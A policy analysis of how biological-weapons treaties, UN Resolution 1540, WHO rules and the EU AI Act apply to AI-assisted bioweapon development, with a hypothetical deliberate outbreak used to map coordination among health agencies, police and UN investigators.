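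An AI model is harder to fit into Article I because it is neither a microbe nor a toxin. The article also bans weapons and equipment, but only equipment designed to use the agents for hostile purposes, and a biological model helps to design agents, not to use them. The better argument for applying the article rests on the word "develop", which the treaty does not define. A government that runs a model to design a weapon has arguably started to develop one before any laboratory work begins.

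### Articles III and IV: assistance and prevention

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) prohibits governments from transferring banned items "to any recipient whatsoever" and from helping a state, a group of states or an international organisation "in any way" to make or acquire them. In 2011 the BWC's Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that the article covers recipients below the national level, which would include a terrorist group.

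Neither promise clearly covers digital help to an individual. The ban on transfers applies to every recipient but concerns physical items. The ban on help is broad enough to include advice or a model file, but it names only states and organisations as recipients. Both promises also bind governments, so a company cannot break them by itself.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best basis for regulating AI developers. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. At later conferences, the parties agreed that this duty includes using criminal law and preventing anyone, including terrorists, from doing what the treaty bans.

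The article does not specify which measures are necessary, so for now each government decides for itself. The answer depends partly on how much AI adds to the threat. If an independent trial showed that chatbots help a great deal, a government that left them untested could hardly claim to have done everything necessary. Article X also requires governments to avoid hampering peaceful biology, so a government that banned all biological AI models as a necessary measure would probably violate Article X.

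### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those outside the BWC. It does not authorise force, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out. The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) sets out the main duties in its first three paragraphs:

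- Governments must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them.
- They must set up domestic controls against the spread of such weapons, including security for "related materials", border checks and export controls.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority. Datan (2005) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution does not depend on a definition of "terrorist". It therefore covers a lone student with no political cause, and also an AI company, at least when the company acts on its own account.

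Related materials are materials, equipment or technology that someone could use to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that are covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or appear on a national control list. Some biological AI models could meet the first condition, since the definition expressly includes design. The second condition is harder to meet, and whether it is met differs for advice, software and model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training).

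Export-control rules often treat technical data and assistance as technology, but they usually exempt information that is already public. They would therefore not cover a chatbot's summary of a textbook, but might cover detailed help with controlled equipment. Control lists already include some software, such as programs made for certain DNA synthesis machines, but mostly omit model weights. The European Union's list of dual-use items, for example, does not include the weights of biological AI models, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026).

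A government could change this by adding certain models to its own list, and the resolution's duties on security and exports would then apply to those models in that country. The United States added model weights to its list in January 2025, when it introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later, a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule did not cover models whose weights were already public.

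The third duty can also be read more broadly. Governments must take "effective measures" against the spread of weapons, "including" controls on related materials, which suggests that other measures may be necessary too. A lawyer could argue that these include safeguards on chatbots. But the specific steps that follow all concern items that someone can store, guard or ship, so a government could reasonably disagree.

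According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a committee of all fifteen Council members follows up on the resolution and has a mandate until 30 November 2032. It reviews what governments report about their laws and helps match requests for assistance with offers. It cannot inspect an AI company or fine a government.

### A state weapons programme that uses AI

Article I clearly bans a government from using AI to create a pathogen for its army, but a secret programme would be difficult to prove. This is because a defence laboratory might use the same model to work out what an enemy could make and to prepare a vaccine, and its computer files could look much the same.

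Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* explains that a government that suspects a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention can either request consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Neither leads automatically to an independent investigation. de Vries and colleagues give the example of Russia's false allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, which no independent fact-finders examined. Without a neutral procedure, a falsely accused government has no way to clear its name, and one that has broken the treaty is protected from exposure.

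Other instruments add little. Government scientists act under their state's authority, so they are not non-state actors under Resolution 1540. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The International Health Regulations would require a report only after an accident at the laboratory had caused a serious outbreak. The African legal framework regulates laboratories through national law, which a government is unlikely to enforce against its own secret programme.

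### A terrorist helped by a commercial chatbot

The terrorist in this case lives in one country and gets help from a chatbot that a company runs in another. Resolution 1540 requires his government to outlaw what he is doing, as does Article IV of the BWC if his country has joined. If it has such a law, the police can arrest him before he succeeds.

The legal duties of the company's home government are less clear. Article IV concerns the development of weapons on a state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, and the terrorist is working abroad. Part of the development arguably takes place on the company's servers, but the parties have never agreed on that reading. Resolution 1540 is more useful because its duty to outlaw assistance does not depend on where the terrorist is.

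Laws against assistance normally apply only to people who know what they are helping with. An employee who deliberately answered a terrorist's questions would be guilty under most such laws. When a model answers automatically and nobody at the company reads the conversation, there may be no guilty person. A company that ignored repeated warnings from its own safety staff would fall between these cases, and its liability would depend on national rules about recklessness or negligence.

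The EU AI Act fills part of this gap because its duties do not depend on criminal intent. If the company offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must assess and reduce that risk even if it has never heard of the terrorist. The Act is the only law or framework considered here that places such a duty directly on the developer. A company can avoid the duty by keeping its model out of the EU market.

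The International Health Regulations would require a government, not the company, to report, and only after an outbreak. The African framework would add little because its main duties concern laboratories.

### A university that releases a biological model

A university that publishes a capable biological model for research has a peaceful purpose, so it does not break the ban in Article I, even if a stranger later downloads the model for a weapons project. The university has also transferred no agent, weapon or banned equipment.

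A government could still use Article IV to justify a rule that the most capable biological models be checked before publication, on the grounds that this is necessary to prevent weapons. The article does not require that conclusion, and no conference of the parties appears to have suggested it. Resolution 1540 gives firmer support for such a rule only if the model, or the technology in it, is on a control list. The WHO's 2022 Framework would apply to the release, but only as voluntary guidance.

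Qureshi and colleagues examined whether the EU AI Act requires the company EvolutionaryScale to assess and reduce the danger that its model ESM3 will be misused. ESM3 proposes new proteins from partial information about their sequence, shape or function. Anyone can download the smallest version for academic research, while the two larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

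The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk probably do not cover ESM3, a model that generates protein sequences. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's guidelines, such a model typically took more than 10^23 computing operations to train and can generate language, and protein sequences do not count as language. The Act's criteria for systemic risk do mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so legislators seem to have considered biology but written an entry test that excludes most biological models.

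Qureshi and colleagues also say that the smallest version passed the computing threshold, with about 10^24 operations, but this does not fit their other figures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units of data would need about 6.5 × 10^21. Their figure probably belongs to the largest version. If so, the version that anyone can download fails the computing test as well as the language test, and the gap in the law is wider than they suggest.

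The Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission could therefore designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose", or rewrite the guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that models that are not general-purpose can also count as a systemic risk. They could also add biological models to the export control list, although that would not affect misuse within the EU. A university could rely on the Act's research exemption.

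*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that biological AI models could be far more dangerous than some models that the EU AI Act regulates. The legal gap is easier to demonstrate than the danger. Qureshi and colleagues call their own risk ratings subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world threat.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | State weapons programme | Terrorist with a chatbot | University release | Who could check |
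|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 190 parties | Article I bans it | The terrorist's government must prevent it; the company's government has a less certain duty | No specific duty; Article IV could support one | Other parties, by consultation or complaint to the Security Council |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Adds little | Governments must outlaw the attempt and deliberate help | Controls apply if the model is on a relevant list | A committee that reviews governments' reports |
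| WHO instruments | Health Regulations bind states; guidance binds nobody | Report a serious outbreak | Report a serious outbreak | Voluntary review of possible misuse | The WHO can ask governments for information |
| African legal framework | Nobody, until a state adopts it in national law | Laboratory rules, if the state enforces them on itself | Rules on agents and laboratories | Main duties do not cover model files | A national agency |
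| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | Excludes military use | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risk | Probably no duty | The Commission's AI Office |

### Are the existing texts broad enough?

People who think the existing texts are enough can borrow much of their case from arguments about synthetic DNA. Alexanian and colleagues argue that the BWC and Resolution 1540 already cover synthetic DNA, and that governments must therefore control it. They rely on the BWC's words "method of production" and on its preamble's aim to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons. They also cite the International Court of Justice, which found in 1996 that the law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use. Two of the four authors work for the Geneva non-profit that offers free DNA screening software, so they have an interest in the conclusion,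 though the legal reasoning does not depend on that.

This reasoning works better for what AI designs than for the AI model itself, which is software and cannot become part of a pathogen as synthetic DNA can. Comparing models to synthetic DNA works better under Article IV, because governments already prevent weapons by controlling things that are not weapons, such as laboratory equipment with peaceful uses.

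The survey of national laws also shows that a broad treaty guarantees little. Every country it identified as having DNA synthesis companies controls exports of some genetic material. But the domestic control lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea name whole pathogens and do not explicitly include synthetic DNA. In 2022, only 40% of UN members had any export control list for biological materials. Governments have regulated DNA this unevenly even though companies have sold it to order for decades, so a general duty alone is unlikely to produce consistent rules on AI.

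Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, objects partly to that unevenness. He directs a centre on future warfare at the US National Defense University and writes in a personal capacity. He does not consider the BWC obsolete, but he thinks its negotiators had state laboratories and stocks of germs in mind. Today the dangerous capability may be a combination of data, design software, ordered DNA and hired laboratory work, spread over several countries and mostly in private hands. Each part can have a peaceful purpose until somebody puts them together. Officials can use a purpose test to condemn the finished weapon, but it gives them little help in deciding when to step in earlier.

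Giordano also says that design files and laboratory instructions now cross borders too easily for export controls to keep up. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, keeps common lists of sensitive items, but its membership is limited and the lists are voluntary. In the UNODA essays on the BWC's fiftieth anniversary, Mely Caballero-Anthony similarly warns that the treaty could become ineffective without specific guidelines on synthetic biology and dual-use research.

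His main remedy is a "living" annex to the BWC that the parties would update on a fixed schedule. It would define new techniques, sort them by risk and describe warning signs in how people work as well as in the germs they hold. The chemical weapons ban already combines a purpose test with lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. A similar annex could give officials something definite to enforce. But it would be hard to keep current for AI models, and the BWC's parties would have to agree on every change unless they also changed how they make decisions.

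### Judging intent from how a laboratory behaves

Some specialists would keep the BWC's definition and find better ways to apply it. *The INTENT Framework*, an NTI paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, argues that the definition is "future-proof" because it depends on purpose rather than technology. But the paper also notes that a scientist's intent is hard to prove and that governments sometimes disagree about what counts as an agent. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands said the BWC did not cover insects.

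INTENT stands for indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Assessors would score a research or production facility from 1 (low risk) to 4 on each indicator.

- Technical risk covers dangerous agents that a facility has no good reason to hold, or cannot contain.
- Executive oversight covers leadership, training and a working biosafety committee.
- Negligence covers missing safety plans, poor records and a failure to vet staff or consider misuse.
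- Transparency covers willingness to share protocols, explain goals and accept audits.

The average of the four scores would determine the facility's tier. Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence and could justify a formal investigation. Because the rating does not accuse anyone of building a weapon, Bijl and colleagues hope governments would accept it more readily than a verdict of guilty or innocent.

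Averaging the scores could make a poor but honest laboratory look worse than a secret but well-managed programme. The programme might score 4 for technical risk and transparency and 1 for oversight and negligence, an average of 2.5, while the laboratory might score 3, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 2.75. Requiring closer examination after any score of 4 would reduce this problem. The framework also needs trained auditors, whom the BWC does not have. Bijl and colleagues accept that governments may fear for their trade secrets, and they want poorer countries to receive help along with the ratings.

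The framework assesses facilities, so it would suit the state programme better than the other two cases. A software company has no pathogen stocks to justify. Assessors could adapt the idea by asking whether a developer tests whether its models give dangerous help with biology, whether outsiders may see the results, and who can stop a release. This would measure carelessness as well as intent, which matters because a company selling a chatbot is more likely to be careless than to intend harm.

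*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), also published by NTI and written for a competition for young specialists, takes the opposite view. It argues that technology is outpacing the BWC's definition and creating an "accountability vacuum", and it proposes expanding the treaty to cover harm to infrastructure and threats that combine computer attacks with biology. A wider definition might help with such attacks, but it would not by itself make AI companies test their models, because the treaty would still bind only governments.

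### What governments could settle by agreement or at home

The parties could clear up several doubts by agreeing on how to read the Biological Weapons Convention. Its main articles never expressly ban the use of biological weapons, but the parties agreed at later conferences that use would violate Article I. They could similarly agree that designing a weapon on a computer counts as developing it, and that Article III covers model files and advice, even when the recipient is an individual. They could also agree that Article IV requires governments to have the most capable models tested, and that a government's duty extends to companies on its territory whose users live abroad.

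Such an agreement would need consensus but no new treaty. The parties used to review the BWC article by article at each Review Conference. In 2022 they dropped that review because they could not agree on its contents, as CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports. Their last agreed interpretation therefore dates from 2016, years before the first widely used chatbots. They could update it at the 2027 conference.

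National law could close most of the gaps in the chatbot and university cases. A parliament could require safety tests, make it an offence to recklessly help a weapons project, and set conditions for publishing the most capable biological models. It could also add those models to a control list, so that Resolution 1540 would support the rule. Giordano wants the BWC's parties to agree on benchmarks for such laws. Officials in a small ministry could then compare their rules with a common minimum instead of having to work out for themselves what "effective" means.

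A shared interpretation of existing law or a national law cannot give an international body the right to inspect a suspected state programme without the government's consent. Governments would have to create that power in a protocol, or the Security Council would have to impose it. Similarly, if a company's home government sees no need for tests, other countries could keep its model out of their markets, but no international body could order the company to test it without a similar new power.

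## Who would do what in a suspected attack

A deliberate outbreak would force health agencies, police and UN weapons officials to work together within days, probably before anyone could prove that it was deliberate. In 2020, the BWC's Implementation Support Unit acknowledged that no organisation would lead the response to a major deliberate outbreak. It was writing for the Global Partnership, a group of donor governments that works against weapons of mass destruction. Several bodies have improved their plans since 2020, but governments have not put any of them in charge.

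In a hypothetical case, doctors in a border district of an African Union member state see thirty people in a week with the same severe and unfamiliar illness. Within two weeks, scientists find features in the pathogen's genome that they cannot easily explain by natural evolution. Police searching a rented room find a laptop with records of long conversations with an AI service, and an invoice from a DNA supplier. The AI company is in a second country and the supplier in a third. All three countries have joined the BWC. By now a neighbouring country has cases too.

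### The first three days

Doctors would be unlikely to suspect an attack at first. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately made more than 700 people ill. Health investigators blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the attack was uncovered only a year later, when the group's leader accused some of his followers. Detection therefore depends mostly on ordinary disease surveillance, which has to work whether or not anyone suspects a crime.

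The International Health Regulations set two time limits. As PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains, national officials must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. CDC's *International Health Regulations*, a guide from the American public health agency, lists the four questions that officials answer to decide:

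- Is it doing serious harm to public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Could it easily spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

A government must notify the WHO if two of the answers are yes. The illness in the border district is both serious and unusual, so the government would have to report it even if nobody had mentioned an attack.

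The WHO should hear about the outbreak within three days of the report reaching the capital. But that period doesn't include the days before the report, when a clinic without a laboratory may be treating the wrong disease. If the WHO learns of the outbreak another way, such as from a news report, it can ask the government to confirm it, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. A government that stays silent breaks the regulations but faces no penalty.

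Governments may hesitate because honest reporting can hurt their countries. During an Ebola outbreak in May 2026, the United States restricted entry for foreigners who had recently been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. Africa CDC's *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions* (2026) objected that such measures damage economies and discourage transparency. A government that suspected an attack would have another reason to wait, because it might have to admit a security failure.

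The regulations also require a notifying government to keep sending the WHO details such as case numbers, laboratory results and the source of the risk, which would include the strange genome. It is much less clear that the government must share what police found on the laptop, and a prosecutor might refuse to release it.

If a notification falls within another international organisation's field, the WHO must then inform that organisation immediately. The regulations name the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the WHO would tell about a radiation accident. The BWC has no equivalent agency. The WHO would probably contact UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, but the regulations do not name it or specify how strong a suspicion should be before the WHO does so.

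### Two emergency declarations

Once the disease has crossed the border, the WHO and the Africa CDC could each declare an emergency. The WHO's Director-General first consults the affected governments. If they do not agree within 48 hours that there is an emergency, the Director-General consults the expert committee and then decides. Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and could overwhelm health systems. Eleven states, including the United States and Germany, rejected the amendments that created this level, most of them temporarily, until their parliaments could approve the changes.

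The Africa CDC follows its own statute. Africa CDC's *Ebola Response* (2026) reports that in May its Director-General, Jean Kaseya, consulted the chair of the African Union Commission and the head of the WHO, and asked a group of experts for advice. Congo and Uganda declared their outbreaks on 15 May, and the agency made its continental declaration on 18 May. It could act just as quickly in the invented case, because neither its procedure nor the WHO's requires anyone to know the cause.

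In August 2024 the Africa CDC declared a continental emergency over mpox, and the WHO declared a global one the next day. CIDRAP's *Africa CDC declares public health emergency for mpox* reports that the WHO's committee had scheduled its meeting before the Africa CDC's announcement, so the African declaration probably did not cause the global one. Chatham House's *The global response to the mpox outbreak in Africa* (2024) called the African declaration a turning point for public health in Africa but noted that the agency's new power was controversial.

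The agencies' next step is a more useful precedent. Under the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Mpox Continental Preparedness and Response Plan for Africa*, they led the response together, with one plan, one budget and one way of monitoring progress. According to the Africa CDC's account in Premium Times' *Africa CDC declares end to Mpox as continental health emergency*, the response raised more than $1 billion and delivered over five million vaccine doses to 16 countries, and confirmed cases fell by 60% between early and late 2025. The agency was judging its own work, and cases might have fallen anyway as people gained immunity. But the figures show that two agencies with overlapping mandates can run one operation for more than a year.

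The Africa CDC and the WHO used the same arrangement for Ebola in 2026. When the Africa CDC declared the emergency, it announced a joint support team with the WHO and sent experts and $2 million of its own money (Africa CDC, 2026). Three weeks later, the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for outbreak preparedness, gave $220.6 million to support their joint plan (APO Group, 2026).

A suspected attack would be harder to manage than a natural outbreak because the response team would also have to work with criminal investigators. More than 130 people attended the meeting that Kaseya called on 16 May. His statement names donor governments, drug companies, and UN health and humanitarian agencies among the participants, but not Interpol or UNODA. That was reasonable for a natural outbreak. In a suspected attack, someone would have to decide when to invite them, and the joint plans do not appear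 to settle this.

Involving a neighbouring country adds another handover. In May 2026 senior officials from 13 countries met in Brazzaville to work on a memorandum of understanding on cross-border health emergencies. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Strengthening cross-border coordination to address health threats in Africa* (2026) attributes delays in past outbreaks to slow data sharing, incompatible computer systems and trouble deploying teams. The memorandum would provide for joint risk assessments and clearer legal arrangements, so that a doctor could see test results from across the border without waiting for two ministries to exchange letters. It was still a proposal at that point, and it would probably not cover police evidence.

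### Police and animal health services

The police would lead the criminal inquiry but would need help from people they rarely work with. Detectives may need help to enter a contaminated room safely, and laboratory technicians may not know that a court can reject a sample if nobody recorded who handled it. Veterinarians would also be needed, because animals may fall ill before people do.

Several programmes in Africa are trying to introduce these people to one another before a crisis. The Health Security Partnership, run by the WHO, the Africa CDC and Germany's Robert Koch Institute, was founded in 2023 to connect the health and security sectors. It works on surveillance of natural, accidental and deliberate threats. The WHO announced that its second phase, from 2025 to 2028, would cover The Gambia, Mali, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Tunisia. Military and security officials first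 joined the programme's discussions of disease surveillance at a review meeting in Johannesburg in April 2026. They and the health officials agreed that structured coordination between the two sectors was still underdeveloped in many countries, according to a newsletter that includes the Global Partnership's *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences*. They asked for formal coordination arrangements and secure ways to share data.

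Interpol has gone further with the police. Its current biosecurity programme supports ten countries, three of them in Africa: Morocco, Nigeria and Tunisia. The Global Partnership's *SIMBA Project Updates* (2026) mentions a workshop in Nigeria on joint criminal and epidemiological investigations. In the same month as the Johannesburg meeting, Interpol and the World Organisation for Animal Health trained vets and police from nine African countries to investigate suspicious outbreaks. In May, Kenyan vets, doctors, laboratory staff and security officials practised responding to a deliberate release of bird flu.

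If the affected country has taken part in one of these programmes, a police officer in the capital may know which epidemiologist to call. Most African Union members have not taken part in Interpol's programme, and trained officers move to other jobs.

### What the AI company knows

The AI company's monitoring system might have flagged the account, and an employee might have closed it, a month before the first patient reached the clinic. The employee would have had no outbreak to connect it to, and the doctors would not know the account existed. Its conversations could be very useful to the doctors, who might learn from them what had made the patients ill, days before laboratories confirmed it.

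The company has no agreed channel to the WHO, the Africa CDC or UNODA, so it would most likely tell the police in its own country. They might contact Interpol, which would pass the message to police in the affected country. Those police would tell the health ministry, which would tell the WHO and the Africa CDC. If each of these five handovers took two days, the information would arrive ten days after the company raised the alarm. Any official along the way could also withhold it as an intelligence secret.

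California and the European Union have rules for reporting AI incidents, but neither requires the recipient of a report to tell a health agency in Africa. In California, large developers must report certain serious incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice gives companies that sign it 10 days to report to the AI Office after they learn that their model was involved in a death.

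Under the International Health Regulations, governments must, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours when they have evidence of a health risk outside their own territory. But this duty applies only when the evidence consists of exported or imported cases, disease-carrying animals or insects, or contaminated goods. A record of suspicious conversations is none of these, so the government of the company's home country could withhold it without breaking the regulations.

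The DNA supplier has the same problem, although the police can identify the supplier from an invoice. Some countries already tell suppliers where to report orders that fail synthesis screening. A formal request for evidence from one government to another can take months, which may be acceptable for a trial but is too slow to help a doctor.

There may also be no company to ask. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that misuse of an open-weight model is difficult to monitor after its release. If the suspect had run such a model on his own laptop, the only record would be there, and the speed of the whole inquiry would depend on whether the police knew to look for it.

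### Consultation, complaint and assistance under the BWC

Article V of the BWC commits the parties to consult and cooperate in solving problems related to the treaty's aims. The affected government could cite it on the day police open the laptop, when it asks the other two governments to help obtain the companies' records. The article sets no deadline for them to answer and does not override their privacy laws.

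If private talks fail, a party can call a formal meeting of all the parties, which should take place within about two months. Cuba used this procedure in 1997 over a crop pest, and Russia used it in June 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting reached an agreed finding. The procedure could help settle whether the AI company's home country had neglected its duty to prevent weapons, but it is far too slow to use during an outbreak.

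An Article VI complaint to the Security Council would be premature in the invented case, because the evidence points to an individual, not a government. If the laptop later showed that he was working for a foreign intelligence service, the affected government could complain and would have to attach its evidence. Russia made the only known Article VI complaint, in October 2022. The following month, two Council members voted for Russia's proposal for an investigation, too few for it to pass even without a veto. Three voted against and ten abstained.

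Article VII requires the parties to help a country that asks for it if the Council decides that a violation of the treaty has put that country in danger. Read strictly, the article has two flaws: a permanent member can block the decision, and a lone criminal cannot violate a treaty that binds only states. The parties have reduced both problems at their review conferences by agreeing that they can send emergency help before the Council decides and by saying that they are willing to help after attacks by attackers other than states.

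No party had invoked Article VII by the time of the Implementation Support Unit's 2020 account. Invoking it means publicly claiming that someone has attacked the country, which few governments would do on early evidence. The affected government can ask the WHO, the Africa CDC and friendly countries for doctors and supplies without making that claim. Article VII would help it most later, if ordinary aid ran short and it wanted to remind other parties of their promise to help.

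Delegates made some progress on Article VII in 2026. UNODA's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that they adopted draft recommendations *ad referendum*, meaning that their governments still had to confirm them. Experts discussed the article at a workshop in May and rehearsed a request for help at a tabletop exercise in July. The UN's *BWC WG Chair and Friends of the Chair* (2026) agenda lists another tabletop exercise on 29 June for the chair of the BWC talks and the diplomats assisting him.

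### The Secretary-General's investigators

The affected government could also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate whether someone had used a biological weapon. The Secretary-General can send a team without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto the investigation. The team still needs permission to enter a country. In March 2013 Syria asked for an investigation of an alleged chemical attack, but Syria and the UN argued over which sites the team could visit, and the team did not reach Damascus until August.

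The team should get access more easily when the host country is the victim and wants answers. But it would need consent to enter the second and third countries, and it has no power to demand records from an AI company or a DNA supplier.

By July 2026 governments had nominated 649 experts, 139 senior consultants and 102 laboratories for such missions, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026). That month, South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases hosted a two-week basic course in which 16 experts from 11 countries planned a mission, took samples, interviewed witnesses and wrote a report. It was the seventh such course since 2022, and if the others were of similar size, only about 110 people had taken one, roughly a sixth of the experts on the roster. The Secretary-General would need a much smaller team, but it would have to include people who know the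 disease, speak the language and can leave home within days.

In 2022 UNODA coordinated a full-scale field exercise in Berlin. The scenario was a fictitious plague outbreak that looked like a biological attack, according to a digest by the Indian research institute IDSA (2025). The exercise tested whether a team could deploy quickly and carry out a complex investigation under pressure. Because the host was willing, it could not test what would happen if a government refused entry. UNODA planned a further simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026. The practice matters because every investigation since the mechanism began in 1987 has concerned chemical weapons. In a biological case, investigators would have to work out where an outbreak started while the disease was still spreading.

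In a 2011 memorandum of understanding with the UN, the WHO agreed to provide technical support to these investigations. WHO health specialists served alongside chemical weapons inspectors on the 2013 team in Syria. Specialists in this role work for the UN mission, separately from the WHO staff who treat patients and track the disease.

The investigators would report whether someone had used a weapon, but not who had used it. The 2013 team confirmed that chemical weapons had killed people near Damascus but had no mandate to say who fired them. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. No permanent UN body is charged with identifying who carried out a biological attack.

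### When patients are also witnesses

Doctors and investigators want many of the same facts, such as where a patient has been, what he has touched and whom he has met. A man who caught the disease while smuggling goods across the border might tell a nurse the truth but lie to a police officer. If people believe that clinics pass names to the police, some will stay at home and infect their families.

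Security services have damaged trust in this way before. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Militants later attacked polio vaccinators. In 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes in its operations.

The WHO also has an institutional reason to be cautious. Governments report outbreaks early partly because they expect the organisation to help them. If its doctors appeared to be collecting evidence of a weapons programme, the next government with an unusual outbreak might keep them out.

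Complete separation would also cause harm. Frightened patients would have to answer the same questions twice, and a hospital laboratory might use up a sample that a court would later need. Health workers and investigators could instead train together but keep separate files. The laboratory would divide each early sample in two, one part for treatment and one sealed as evidence. Health staff would tell investigators about unusual patterns without naming patients, and patients would decide whether to speak to the UN team. The police would still need a court order to see medical records in countries whose law requires one. Doctors would still face the conflict, but they would know in advance what they had to pass on and what they could refuse.

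Rumours would add to the pressure. The Global Partnership's study of Russian disinformation, which covered more than 200 sources on eight African countries, found repeated claims about secret Western laboratories and invented outbreaks, with Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa as the main targets. The group's members are mostly Western governments, which have an interest in the subject, but such stories are a risk whoever spreads them. If the health minister called the outbreak natural and the police chief called it an attack, many people would believe neither. The agencies would need to agree early on one spokesperson and on what that person would say while the cause was unknown.

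### A division of roles

The affected government should stay in charge of the response on its own territory whatever the cause, and the WHO and the Africa CDC should run one joint team to support it. Handing command to a weapons body once an attack was suspected would waste time and put people in charge who have never managed an epidemic. In 2014 the UN set up a special mission to coordinate the Ebola response in West Africa, partly because the WHO had reacted slowly. Critics said the mission duplicated existing structures, and it closed after less than a year.

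| Task | Lead | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | National governments, through rules for laboratories, AI companies and DNA suppliers | WHO and Africa CDC guidance and training; BWC parties; the Resolution 1540 committee | No international body checks AI models |
| Detection | The national public health institute | WHO, Africa CDC, animal health services, neighbouring countries | AI companies have no agreed way to warn health agencies |
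| Response | The affected government, with a joint WHO–Africa CDC support team | UN humanitarian agencies; BWC parties under Article VII | No agreed point at which police and weapons officials join |
| Attribution: the crime | National police | Interpol; police in the companies' home countries | Slow requests for evidence held abroad |
| Attribution: use of a weapon | The Secretary-General's Mechanism | WHO, World Organisation for Animal Health, nominated laboratories | It establishes whether a weapon was used, not who used it |

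Attribution has two rows because courts and governments need to establish different things. A court needs proof against a particular person, while governments deciding on sanctions need to know whether a state was involved. Both inquiries can take years. The Federal Bureau of Investigation has far more money than most African police forces, and it took almost seven years to name its suspect after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

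### Tools for better coordination

The UN BioRisk Working Group is a permanent group that brings weapons and health officials together. The Secretary-General set it up in August 2020, and UNODA and the WHO lead it jointly. It involves 30 organisations, according to UNODA's *The Geneva Disarmament Conversation Series discusses Coordination in Addressing Biorisks*. UNODA's *About the UN BioRisk Working Group (UN-BRWG)* describes the group's first two years, when members surveyed the UN's readiness, wrote guidance on deliberate attacks, tried out a staff exchange and tested the guidance with senior officials in a tabletop exercise. They are now trying to build a framework for biological emergencies into the UN's general crisis policy.

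That framework grew out of a project the Implementation Support Unit had coordinated since 2017. It describes what each organisation already does in an emergency and how they could work together, but it is not binding. The drafters modelled it on a joint plan for radiation emergencies, which rests on two treaties adopted after the Chernobyl accident. Those treaties require governments to give early warning, and they give the International Atomic Energy Agency a central role. The biological framework has no such treaties behind it, so it could not settle a dispute between two organisations.

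The Africa CDC was also not listed among the organisations that took part in the project in 2020, though Interpol, the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health were. An agreement between the secretariats of UNODA and the Africa CDC could correct this by naming a duty officer on each side, setting a time limit for calling the other and listing the facts to share first. Secretariats can sign such an agreement in months, without a vote by their members. The WHO's memorandum on UN investigations shows that this kind of agreement can be useful in the field. But no secretariat can promise to share information that a government gave it in confidence.

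Liaison staff could deal with problems nobody foresaw when writing the agreement. An Interpol officer attached to the joint support team could explain to the doctors why a laptop had to stay sealed, and could ask foreign police for the one fact the doctors needed. This would cost a few salaries. The risk is that patients would see a police officer in the health team, so the officer should work at headquarters and stay out of clinics. Such arrangements also depend heavily on individuals, and a good working relationship can end when one of them changes jobs.

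Exercises show whether these arrangements work. In November 2019, 45 people from 19 UN offices and other international organisations took part in a remote exercise to test whether they could reach one another in an emergency. An out-of-date telephone number can delay a response by a day. Kenya's bird flu exercise tested the national arrangements. The participants named for the two exercises include no AI companies. The next exercise could start with a call from an AI company's safety team at two in the morning, and the organisers could time how long the warning took to reach a doctor. The Africa CDC and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations planned pilot projects on AI and biosecurity for 2026, which could include such a test.

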